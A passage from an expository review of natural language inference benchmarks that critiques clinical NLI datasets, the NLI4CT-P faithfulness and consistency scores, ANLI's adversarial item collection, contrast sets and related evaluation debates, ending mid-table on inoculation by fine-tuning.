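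SNLI's crowd workers also tend to use generic terms and denials. Only the neutral pattern depends on medical training, so expertise changed one of the clues without removing any. Herlihy and Rudinger also used adversarial filtering, which trains simple classifiers and sets aside the items they classify easily. Models did worse on the remaining difficult items, though some of that drop results from how the procedure selects them.

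Each item in MedNLI also has only one doctor's label, so the data can't show how often a second doctor would have disagreed.

Romanov and Shivade suggest using NLI to find patients who qualify for a clinical trial, by checking sentences in the patients' notes against the trial's eligibility criteria. Later datasets use clinical trial reports as premises.

### Five edits to one statement

One of these datasets, NLI4CT-P, comes from SemEval, a yearly series of competitions on shared language tasks. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, describe how they made it from an earlier dataset, NLI4CT. The premises in NLI4CT are sections of 1,000 breast cancer trial reports from ClinicalTrials.gov, and cover eligibility, treatment, results or adverse events. Each of the 2,400 statements is about one trial or compares two, and experts labelled it as either entailment or contradiction,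 with no neutral option.

The new version adds edited copies of the 500 test statements and the 200 development statements. GPT-3.5 wrote the edits and people corrected them, except for the appended definitions, which come from a thesaurus published by the US National Cancer Institute. The paper illustrates each type of edit on a statement that its trial report entails.

| Edit | Result | Correct label | Test items |
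|---|---|---|---|
| None | The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days. | Entailment | 500 |
| Paraphrase | The primary clinical trial's intervention treatment plan has a duration of 14 days. | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Appended definition | "Lacks energy refers to whether an individual has/had a lack of energy", plus the original | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | … lasts 2 weeks | Entailment | 224 |
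| Contradiction rephrasing | … spans an entire year | Contradiction | 1,500 |
| Numerical contradiction | … lasts a total of 3 hours | Contradiction | 276 |

Each statement went through each type of edit three times. Numerical edits are rarer because they only work on statements that contain a number or a unit, and because reviewers threw out the poor ones. The organisers left the training data unedited and kept the types of edit secret until testing ended, to stop systems from learning them. Several teams trained on similar edits they had made themselves, so their scores partly reflect that training.

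The definitions serve the same purpose as "and true is true" in Naik and colleagues' stress tests, and they nearly double the length of a statement. Unlike that phrase, they resemble medical text, though a sentence about the length of a trial wouldn't normally begin by defining fatigue. A strict reader could object that the trial report doesn't establish the definition, but Jullien and colleagues treat the definitions as true everywhere, so adding one doesn't change the label.

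The labels of the contradiction rephrasings are less reliable. Jullien and colleagues label them all as contradictions because each one contradicts the original statement. This works if the report entails the original, but about half of the originals are false, and a statement that contradicts a false one can be true. For example, if a trial lasted a year, changing "14 days" to "an entire year" would make a false statement true. Two incompatible statements can also both be false, so most of these edits probably have the right label. For the rest, the dataset relies on its human reviewers.

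### Faithfulness and consistency

Jullien and colleagues introduced two measures for the edited statements. Let x be an original statement, x′ an edited version, f the model's answer (1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction), and N the number of pairs included in the measure.

Faithfulness = (1/N) × Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|, over pairs where the edit changes the correct label and the model got x right.

Consistency = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |f(x) − f(x′)|), over pairs where the correct label stays the same.

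A model that accepts "14 days" and rejects "an entire year" adds 1 to the faithfulness sum. If it accepts "14 days" and rejects "2 weeks", it adds nothing to the consistency sum. By design, consistency does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that wrongly rejects both "14 days" and "2 weeks" is fully consistent.

A model that always gives the same answer has a perfect consistency of 1.0 under these formulas. In *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi, 2024), fine-tuning accidentally produced a ClinicalBERT that always answered "contradiction" and a Clinical-Longformer that almost always answered "entailment". The table compares their competition scores with the values the formulas give.

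| Answer | F1 | Consistency, formula | Consistency, received | Faithfulness, formula | Faithfulness, received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Always "entailment" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The consistency scores differ because of a bug that the organisers later corrected. The faithfulness of 1.00 is a separate problem: the formula should exclude pairs whose original statement the model got wrong, but the competition's program evidently did not exclude them. Every edit that changes a label turns an entailment into a contradiction, so a model that always answers "contradiction" gets all the originals of those edits wrong. The formula should then exclude every pair, leaving nothing to average.

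The task paper describes its F1 as an average over both labels, which would be 0.33 for a model that always answers "contradiction" or one that always answers "entailment". Their scores of 0.00 and 0.67 instead fit an F1 for entailment alone, on a test set where half the original statements are entailed. Always answering "entailment" therefore scores 0.67, and six of the 25 teams in the paper scored lower.

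Even with the formula applied correctly, a bias towards "contradiction" raises faithfulness. Suppose a model never reads the input and answers "contradiction" at random 90% of the time. Among the pairs whose original it happened to get right, it would reject 90% of the edited versions, giving a faithfulness of 0.90. Its consistency would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Both would be good scores in the competition, and only its F1, about 0.17, would be poor.

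Real systems show the same pattern. Aguiar and colleagues list a leaderboard entry that tied for the best faithfulness in the competition, 0.95, but had an F1 of 0.06. In their own tests, Flan-T5-large had an F1 of 0.53 and a faithfulness of 0.63 with one solved example in the prompt. Adding a correct and an incorrect explanation to the example made it predict entailment less often, so its faithfulness rose to 0.85 while its F1 fell to 0.28. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, make the same point about their own entry and warn that high faithfulness may only mean more "contradiction" answers.

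Adding edits that make false statements true would largely fix this. The 90% guesser would accept only a tenth of those statements, so with equal numbers of both kinds of edit, its faithfulness would be about 50% or lower.

### The 2024 results and their correction

More than 100 people registered for the competition, and 25 teams published papers about their systems. The table lists the four teams with the highest F1, the highest-ranked team that used a single fine-tuned encoder without extra data, and one outlier.

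| Team | Model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency, first published | Consistency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Lisbon Computational Linguists | Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR 10.7B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| BD-NLP | DeBERTa-large | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
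| Concordia University | BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The F1 scores come from 500 statements, so differences of two or three points between teams could be due to chance. GPT-4 was the only one of these models that its team did not fine-tune, and *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) reports no sign that GPT-4 had been trained on the test data.

The last column comes from an *Erratum* by the organisers. Their program had compared answers to edited statements with the correct labels, which measures accuracy, instead of with the model's answers to the originals. The correction raised every team's score. Concordia's BART changed most, from the lowest consistency of the 25 teams to the highest. Its faithfulness of 0.03 suggests that it accepted nearly everything and so barely distinguished true statements from false ones. It can still rank first because consistency measures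 only whether a model's answer stays the same after the edit, not whether it is correct, so the score is not informative enough on its own.

The correction also reverses one of the paper's main comparisons. Jullien and colleagues reported an average faithfulness of 0.719 and an average consistency of 0.67, and concluded that systems handled label-changing edits better than label-preserving ones. The corrected consistency scores average 0.78, which is higher than the average faithfulness. (The 25 faithfulness scores in the paper average only 0.69, or 0.72 without BART.) The *Erratum* maintains that the paper's overall conclusions are unchanged, but the corrected scores contradict the conclusion that systems handled label-changing edits better.

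They also calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the teams matched the F1 ranking. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.62 for faithfulness and 0.8 for consistency. The 0.8 is unsurprising because it compares accuracy on original statements with accuracy on reworded ones. With the corrected scores, the correlation drops to about 0.45. The two measures therefore contain information that F1 lacks, though part of what consistency adds is how often a model gives the same answer to everything.

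Among the ten teams with the best F1, the published correlations with F1 were 0.32 for faithfulness and −0.12 for consistency. Jullien and colleagues suggest that the best systems may have neglected consistency while optimising F1, but ten teams within a five-point range of F1 are too few to support that, even before the correction.

The old scores suggest that consistency also covered pairs of statements with different meanings. A model that always answered "contradiction" got 0.62 under the faulty program, but it could have got at most 0.53 if consistency covered only paraphrases, definitions and numerical paraphrases. The higher figure fits if the program chose pairs by label, as the formula specifies, which brings in roughly 890 contradiction edits of statements that were already false. For example, "lasts 14 days" and "lasts a year" may both be false of a given trial, but they do not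 mean the same thing. Such pairs probably made up about a fifth of those behind the 2024 scores, although the paper presents consistency as a test on statements with the same meaning.

### What the edits revealed about one system

Scores for each type of edit are more useful than the totals. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues concluded that their system, a SOLAR model with two solved examples in the prompt, was too sensitive to changes of wording. Their figures suggest that changes of units affected it but ordinary rewording hardly did. The model recognised 73% of the entailed original statements, 72% of the entailed paraphrases, and 63% of the entailed numerical paraphrases.

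They followed this up by hand. In one report, a treatment cycle took 21 days, but the model accepted a statement that the cycle took 30. It also accepted 28 and 31 but rejected the other values they tried between 26 and 34. All three are lengths of a month, so the model had probably associated a cycle with a month instead of comparing the figures. When they changed the number in the report instead, the model accepted the statement every time, even for nonsensical values. The error disappeared when they removed the solved examples from the prompt. A few minutes of such probing gives a clearer diagnosis than a faithfulness score, and the edited statements showed where to look.

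The measures can also distinguish models with similar F1 scores. GPT-4 entries averaged 0.77 on F1 and DeBERTa entries 0.76, but average faithfulness was 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for DeBERTa. Jullien and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had overfitted. The same gap could arise if GPT-4 were more inclined to answer "contradiction", and comparing how many entailed originals each model labels correctly would help to distinguish these explanations.

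### Forty items with knowledge probes

A year later, the same three researchers wrote *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) to test whether a model fails on a clinical item because it lacks a medical fact or because it doesn't apply a fact it has. They took a different approach, writing templates for four families of reasoning and filling in ten examples of each. This time there are three labels, including neutral.

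The table gives one example per family. The accuracies are averages over six models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Family | Premise and statement | Label in the template | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on probes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Eight of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with silver sulfadiazine. / The drug speeds up healing. | Contradiction | 46 | 93 |
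| Compositional grounding | A diabetic woman with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of metformin. / It should improve her blood sugar and protect her heart and kidneys. | Contradiction | 5 | 96 |
| Epistemic verification | A woman has a fever, flank pain and *E. coli* in her urine. Her doctor suspects a pulled muscle. / She has a urinary tract infection. | Entailment | 24 | 93 |
| Risk state abstraction | Of 70 patients, 20 had pain at the injection site and three had a heart attack. / The highest risk was from injection-site pain. | Contradiction | 9 | 86 |

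Each item has two probes, statements that the model must judge true or false. For the metformin item, the true probe is that the dose is unsafe because severe kidney disease raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The false probe is that the dose is acceptable. A model that judges both correctly evidently has the relevant fact.

The six models were o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and LLaMA 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Jullien and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 0.918 on the probes and 0.25 on the main items, although their listed model scores average about 0.21. They asked each question ten times, and on average 87% of the answers to an item agreed, so the errors were not random.

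They conclude that the models have the clinical knowledge but lack the "structured, composable internal representations" needed to use it, and that larger models alone will not fix this. Some of the outputs they quote do contain plain mistakes. One used the 40% healing rate as evidence of faster healing, with no untreated group for comparison. Another described the evidence as favouring a urinary infection but gave the answer "contradiction" because the doctor had suggested something else. A third treated pneumonia as ruled out because it was unlikely.

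### Whether the labels or the models are wrong

The low scores depend on labels that a careful reader could dispute. The paper defines a contradiction as a pair of sentences that cannot both be true. Eight healed wounds with no comparison group can't show whether silver sulfadiazine speeds up healing, so by this definition the correct label is neutral. In discussing its results, the paper also calls neutral the correct label and praises an output that gave it. But the template's label is "contradiction", so if the scoring followed the template, that output counted as an error.

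The metformin item has the same problem. A drug can be too dangerous to prescribe and still lower a patient's blood sugar, so the premise makes the statement bad medical advice but not impossible. One of the answers the paper criticises for this item was "neutral". In the injection-site item, "highest patient risk" could mean the most likely harm or the worst one. The template's expected answer depends on counting severity, a rule that is stated in the probe but not in the main item.

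None of the templates has "neutral" as its label, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score zero in all four families. A model that always answered "contradiction" would get full marks on causal attribution and compositional grounding, far ahead of every model tested. A fixed label makes it impossible to separate reasoning from a preference for one answer. The one-way edits in NLI4CT-P create the same problem for measuring faithfulness.

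The ranking of the models also supports this. On risk items, o3 scored 0% with both kinds of prompt, while the tiny LLaMA 3.2 did best, with 27% and 25%. Random guessing among three labels would score 33%, so a model that scores zero on every attempt must disagree with the answer key systematically. Jullien and colleagues attribute such results to crude rules of thumb, such as treating the most frequent side effect as the riskiest. Models would also get these results if they applied "entailment" and "contradiction" more strictly than the answer key does. Counting how many wrong answers were "neutral" would do much to distinguish the two explanations.

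The paper's interpretation is most convincing for the epistemic verification family. The template includes both entailments and contradictions, and most doctors would accept the urinary infection as almost certain, which is the usual standard in NLI. Accuracy was still only 24%, and no model scored above 33%.

The gap between probes and main items is so large that ten examples per family are enough to show it is not due to chance, but they are too few to rank the models or measure a skill. Ten answers to the same item are mostly repeats of one another, so each score rests on about ten observations. A model that fails all ten could have a true accuracy as high as 28%, and one that gets three right could be anywhere from 11% to 60% (95% Wilson intervals). These ranges also apply only to items from the same template, and a clinician's idea of causal reasoning includes much more than noticing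 a missing control group.

The comparison with the probes isn't quite fair either. A probe has two possible answers instead of three, and it supplies the argument, so the model only has to recognise a sound explanation, whereas in the main item it has to find the problem unprompted. That difference is part of what Jullien and colleagues wanted to measure, and it matters in a clinic, where nobody points out the relevant fact in advance. But the wording of the probes may also help the model, since the false ones contain phrases such as "no risk", "despite the lack of" and "completely ruled out". Testing a classifier given only the probes, without the patient's details, would show how much these phrases reveal about the answer.

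Even if every label were right, the scores could not establish what the models represent internally, because they measure only the models' answers. The scores also vary more than one would expect if they reflected a fundamental limit. On causal items, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 32% when asked directly, and GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 22% to 64% when it reasoned step by step.

In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the CARENLI system around the same four families. It sends each item to a solver designed for its family, and other components plan, verify and refine the answer. They describe models as falling back on rules of thumb "when inference is underspecified", which is a more modest claim than saying that models are fundamentally limited. If a family-specific solver does better, however, this could be because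 its instructions explain how the benchmark uses its labels.

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and rerunning the 40 items on current models would be easy. It would be more informative to pair each item with a valid counterpart, such as the same dose of metformin for a patient with healthy kidneys, or the same healing rate beside a much lower one in a randomised control group. A model that labelled both versions correctly could not be defaulting to one label.

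## Items written by people to fool a model or flip a label

A template can only expose a weakness that its designer already suspected, but a person who sees a model's answers can keep trying dates, idioms or half-truths until one fools the model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to do this for *Adversarial NLI*. Their dataset, ANLI, has three rounds, each with a stronger target model than the last.

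### How ANLI's writers worked

One item from the third round starts with a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field in the middle of a game. Players escorted it off while the crowd chanted its name. The item came about as follows:

1. A worker received the story as a premise, along with a target label. The label was entailment, which the instructions phrased as "definitely correct".
2. The worker wrote the hypothesis "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field."
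3. The target model answered "neutral", and the worker saw the probability it gave each label. If the model had answered "entailment", the worker would have tried another hypothesis for the same story and label. The limit was five tries in the first round and ten in the others.
4. The worker explained why the label was right and guessed that the word "believed" had misled the model.
5. Two other workers checked the pair, and both chose entailment. If they had disagreed with each other, a third would have broken the tie.
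6. At the end of each round, the researchers set aside verified errors as development and test items. They added the remaining data to the training set and trained a new target model for the next round.

Workers earned a bonus for every verified model error. Some test items come from workers whose writing never appears in the training data, so a model can't score higher on those items by learning the workers' writing habits.

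| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-large | Several RoBERTa-large models | Several RoBERTa-large models |
| Target's training data | SNLI and MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, older entailment data |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
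| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Hypotheses that seemed to fool the target (%) | 29.7 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Verified errors (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers converted to NLI. The RoBERTa models in each later round differed only in their random seeds, and a worker faced one chosen at random on each turn. The slight rise in errors in round 3 probably comes from the new kinds of text, since the verified error rate on Wikipedia premises fell to 6.9%.

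In rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent model errors. People trying to fool a model evidently often write items whose labels other people dispute, so without verification ANLI would have had many doubtful labels, as the raw output of TextFooler does.

The training set is less adversarial than its name suggests because it includes the hypotheses that the target model got right, and nobody verified those hypotheses. The published error rates imply that only about 6% of the training items are verified model errors.

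A linguist who read 500 development items from each round flagged 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. A few others look doubtful. In one, Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing" in a survey, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The official label is contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all", but the model's answer, entailment, is logically correct.

Another label is out of date. The premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same title. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the label is entailment because the worker wrote the hypothesis in 2019, when those ages were correct. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses today's date would be marked wrong. Most of ANLI's numerical items involve dates and ages, so other labels may also be out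 of date.

### Why the target model does badly on its own round

The table gives the accuracy of fine-tuned encoders on ANLI's test sets in 2019. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 target) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT | The same, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT | The same, plus rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
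| RoBERTa (round 2 target) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa (round 3 target) | The same, plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT | All of the above, plus round 3 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | All of the above, plus round 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | All of the above, plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored zero on round 1 only because the test set consists of items it got wrong, and the zeros in the comparison of TextFooler's items have the same kind of cause. The RoBERTa targets scored above zero on their own rounds because a worker had to fool only one of several models, and another might label the same item correctly. But they scored well below chance, so the models must have shared most of their errors.

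RoBERTa scored lower than BERT on the ANLI rounds written to fool it, although it is the better encoder by most measures. The round 2 target, a RoBERTa, scored 90.9% on matched MNLI, against 86.3% for the BERT trained on round 1, and it was also far ahead on round 1. On round 2, it scored 19.3% and BERT scored 32.6%. On round 3, the target scored 20.4% and the BERT with rounds 1 and 2 in its training data scored 33.4%. The RoBERTas had also trained on FEVER, but adding FEVER changed RoBERTa's round 2 score by only about a point, so it can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the items were chosen from RoBERTa's errors, which means some of ANLI's difficulty comes from the choice of target model rather than from the language.

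More training narrows this gap but may not close it. When all three encoders train on all the data, RoBERTa leads XLNet by six points on round 1, where BERT was the target, but trails it by two points on round 2 and four on round 3. The two-point difference could be due to chance. BERT is about a point behind RoBERTa on these rounds when both train on the same data. Nie and colleagues write that BERT outperforms RoBERTa there, but they compare it with a RoBERTa model that had not trained on round 3.

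Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on all the data with the premises removed, leaving only the hypotheses. It scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Including the premises raised the score by 24 points on round 1 but by less than three points on each of the other two. They conclude that the later test sets are too hard for the models of the time.

The scores also show that ANLI has artefacts, since a hypothesis-only model should score near 33% without them. These artefacts mostly differ from those in SNLI and MNLI. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained only on those two datasets scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI. If a hypothesis contains a familiar clue that points to the right label, the target model is likely to answer correctly, and the item never reaches the test set. The workers evidently introduced new clues that the target model hadn't yet learned. Epoch AI's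 *Adversarial NLI*, a short description of the benchmark, credits it with fewer superficial patterns than earlier datasets. That comparison is fair, since the hypothesis-only model trained on everything scored 71.4% on SNLI.

### Scores of newer models

Kiela and colleagues note that in 2020 GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI when given a few solved examples in its prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis have since tested four hosted models by prompting them instead of fine-tuning them.

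| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, reasoning before it answers | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the others are newer. Grok's scores cover only the first 400 items of each task, so their margin of error is about four points. The order of the other three is not a reliable ranking of general ability. GPT-4o's result comes from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answer words, and a model's bias towards one label can lower its score by many points on a three-way choice.

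DeepSeek-V4-Pro is less than three points ahead of the 2019 XLNet, which averaged 55.1%, but XLNet was trained on over 160,000 ANLI items. A prompted model is more comparable to the RoBERTa that averaged 32.8% after training on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER but not on ANLI.

Grok did better on ANLI than on MNLI, while every encoder in the 2019 results did better on MNLI. ANLI's difficulty may come partly from weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa that a very different model might not share, which would explain the difference. However, Grok was tested on small samples, and, as with HANS, a newer model may have trained on the items.

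Individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label 84–86% of the time, about the same as for SNLI and MNLI, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Grok's 77.9% may be closer to the achievable maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests.

Differences in prompting also make published scores hard to compare. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), for instance, presents solved examples as earlier conversation turns before each round 3 item. If another model is tested without examples, the difference between the two scores could be partly due to the prompt.

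### Flipping the label with a small edit

People can also write difficult items without trying to fool any model. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct, changing no more than necessary.

Some workers edited only the hypothesis. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Others edited only the premise. In "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair", "woman" became "person", so the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" went from entailed to neutral.

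For each original pair, workers edited the premise once and the hypothesis once to fit each of the two other possible labels. These four revisions per pair turned 400 originals into 1,600 revised test pairs. Three more workers checked every pair. The researchers dropped about 9% of the originals because they lacked a full set of valid edits.

The table shows the accuracy of a BERT and a hypothesis-only classifier, both trained on all of SNLI.

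| Test pairs | BERT (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4 | 69.0 |
| Revised hypothesis | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Revised premise | 54.3 | 15.4 |

The classifier's 15.4% accuracy on the revised premises follows almost exactly from the design. Each original hypothesis appears with two revised premises, one for each label it didn't originally have. A classifier that can't see the premise gives the same answer both times, so it is wrong twice if it gives the original label and right once otherwise. If its accuracy on the originals is *a*, its accuracy on the revised premises should be (1 − *a*)/2. Here *a* is 0.69, which gives 15.5%.

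BERT must have used the premise, because it scored 54.3% and a classifier that ignores the premise can't score above 50% on these pairs. But its score fell by 36 points, which suggests that it often kept the original answer after the edit had made it wrong. The revised hypotheses are a weaker test because they still contain clues to the label. The hypothesis-only classifier got 53.2% of them right, well above the 34.6% it would get by always choosing the most common label.

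### Credit only for a whole group

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used small edits to score models more strictly. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, usually with a different correct answer. The researchers had experts on each dataset write the edits, and they recommend writing them without looking at a model's answers, so that the items don't reflect the quirks of one system.

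Contrast consistency is the share of groups in which the model gets every item right, including the original. Under the consistency measure in NLI4CT-P, by contrast, a model earns credit for repeating its answer even when the answer is wrong. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on contrast consistency if every group contains more than one label.

In the following invented group, the hypothesis is always "The patient takes a blood thinner." Suppose a model answers "entailment" if the premise mentions warfarin, "contradiction" if it contains "no", and "neutral" otherwise.

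| Premise | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes warfarin every evening. | Entailment | Right |
| The patient takes a tablet every evening. | Neutral | Right |
| The patient takes no medicine. | Contradiction | Right |
| The patient's husband takes warfarin every evening. | Neutral | Wrong |

The model labels three of the four items correctly but gets no credit for the group. That is reasonable here, because its error on the fourth item shows that its labels did not depend on who takes the drug.

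Now suppose a model is right on 85% of the items in 100 such groups. It makes 60 errors on 400 items, and its consistency depends on where they fall:

| How the 60 errors fall | Groups entirely right (%) |
|---|---|
| Four to a group | 85 |
| Independently of one another | 52 |
| No more than one to a group | 40 |

The middle figure is 0.85⁴. A model with 85% accuracy can fail on more than half of the groups. Larger groups lower the score because a model has more chances to make an error, so consistency scores for groups of different sizes aren't comparable.

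None of the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited is for NLI. The closest is probably PERSPECTRUM, where a model decides whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original items and 85.7% on the edited ones, and got both items right in 78.8% of pairs. People's accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.3%, so the edited items weren't much harder in themselves.

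On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, RoBERTa got 71.1% of edited items right and 59.0% of groups entirely right. A group is an original item and its edited versions, almost six items on average. If errors were independent, only about 17% of groups that size would have been entirely right, so the errors must have clustered in certain groups, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

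Kaushik and colleagues report accuracy on individual pairs, not on groups made up of an original and its revisions. But BERT's accuracy on the revised premises was 54.3%, so it got every version right for at most 54.3% of the originals.

A high consistency score doesn't prove that a model has learned the task. Gardner and colleagues point out that experts can't write every variation of an item, so a contrast set can show that a model fails near that item but can't confirm that the model gets all the nearby variations right.

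### The objection to collecting a model's errors

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that ordinary test sets are too easy and contain artefacts, but argue that collecting examples that a model gets wrong doesn't fix these problems.

A test of language understanding should cover everything the task requires, but a test set written to fool one model may not. If the target model already handles simple negation well, few items about simple negation will fool it, so the test set will include few of them. A later model that handles simple negation badly would lose almost no points.

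ANLI's contents are consistent with this worry. Numbers appear in 30% of the round 1 hypotheses, against 8–9% in MNLI. In the linguist's samples, the share of items that required numerical reasoning fell from 38% in round 1 to 10% in round 3. Both the target model and the source texts changed between those rounds, and Wikipedia articles are full of dates, so either change could have caused the drop. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) also describes ANLI's hypotheses as depending on fine details such as a date, a number, a comparison or an embedded clause. Testing these details is legitimate, but their frequency in ANLI is weak evidence of how often they matter in ordinary text.

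The other criticism is that such a test can reward models that are "different without being better". Suppose a researcher has 1,000 valid items and keeps the 100 that model A gets wrong:

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 items | Errors among the 100 kept | Score on the 100 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 150 | 30 | 70 |

Model B fixes 40 of A's errors and makes no new ones, but it scores far below C, the worst of the three overall. C scores well because most of its errors are on items that the researcher threw away. Such a reversal occurred in practice on round 2 of ANLI, where BERT outscored a stronger RoBERTa. Bowman and Dahl warn that developers could exploit this by avoiding the target model's pre-training data, so that their own model makes different mistakes.

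Bowman and Dahl are more favourable to contrast sets, which they list among the promising ways for experts to repair a crowdsourced test. Nobody selects these items for the errors a model makes on them, so both criticisms apply less strongly. However, Bowman and Dahl note elsewhere that items written by researchers tend to favour the phenomena that researchers already study.

### The case for Dynabench

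Kiela and colleagues published their defence of adversarial collection in the same month. It deals with many of Bowman and Dahl's objections, though it isn't a direct reply to them. Dynabench is a website where people try to fool current models and others verify the results. Its NLI task begins with ANLI's three rounds and adds a fourth.

Kiela and colleagues agree that the method may produce unnatural data, and recommend combining it with data collected in other ways, preferably from natural sources. They would test each model on every earlier round and on good fixed test sets, to prevent a cycle in which new models relearn old mistakes. They also accept that nobody can select items with future models in mind, but hope that today's models, taken together, are good enough for their errors to lie close to the real limits of the task.

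They suggest using several models with different architectures if the items depend too heavily on one target, and round 4 uses two models. They add that ANLI's results do not differ dramatically between models, so the problem may not be serious yet. That is hard to accept because the targets in rounds 2 and 3 scored 13 points below a weaker encoder. Those rounds used several models, but all were RoBERTas.

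Using target models with a mix of architectures should reduce reversals like the one between B and C. It improves coverage much less, because anything that all the target models handle well will still be rare in the test. Only ordinary test data can cover those cases. Kiela and colleagues want to report results on that data alongside the adversarial results, while Bowman and Dahl want it to be the main benchmark, so in practice they disagree mostly about which score the field should use to set its priorities.

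An ANLI item cost about $1.00 to write and verify, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues argue that adversarial datasets could still be good value if they remain useful for longer.

Bowman and Dahl also think adversarial competitions could be useful for comparing how hard it is to find valid errors in different systems. People would try to fool each system directly, so no system would be tested on items selected against another. ANLI's verified error rates are a rough version of this measure, and their fall from 18.3% to 8.1% after round 1 is better evidence of progress than any model's score on a single round's test set. A fair comparison between systems, though, would require keeping the writers' skill, the premises and the number of tries the same.

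The error rates that Kiela and colleagues publish for Dynabench can't yet be used for such comparisons. They report a verified error rate of 33.2% for NLI, over four rounds and 170,294 items. ANLI's three rounds account for 169,265 of those items and have a verified error rate of 9.5%. Even if every remaining item were an error, the overall rate would be only about 10%, so the 33.2% must measure something else, perhaps the fourth round alone.

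## What a low or high score shows about a model

A low score on a challenge set has four common causes. The model may lack an ability the items require. It may be able to learn that ability but have trained on data that rarely required it. The official labels may be wrong or disputable. Or the people who built the set may have kept items because this model, or a closely related one, got them wrong. These causes often occur together, and the score alone is not enough to identify which ones apply.

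### Training on a few challenge items

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell a missing ability from a gap in the training data. They give the model a small dose of challenge items, by analogy with a vaccine, and see how it adapts:

1. Train the model on the original data and test it on both the original and the challenge test sets.
2. Continue training on a small sample of challenge items, from a handful to several hundred. Stop when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the sample.
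3. Test the model again on both sets, using challenge items that it has not trained on.

They tried this on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, with ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model.

| Challenge score afterwards | Original score afterwards | Liu and colleagues' interpretation | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
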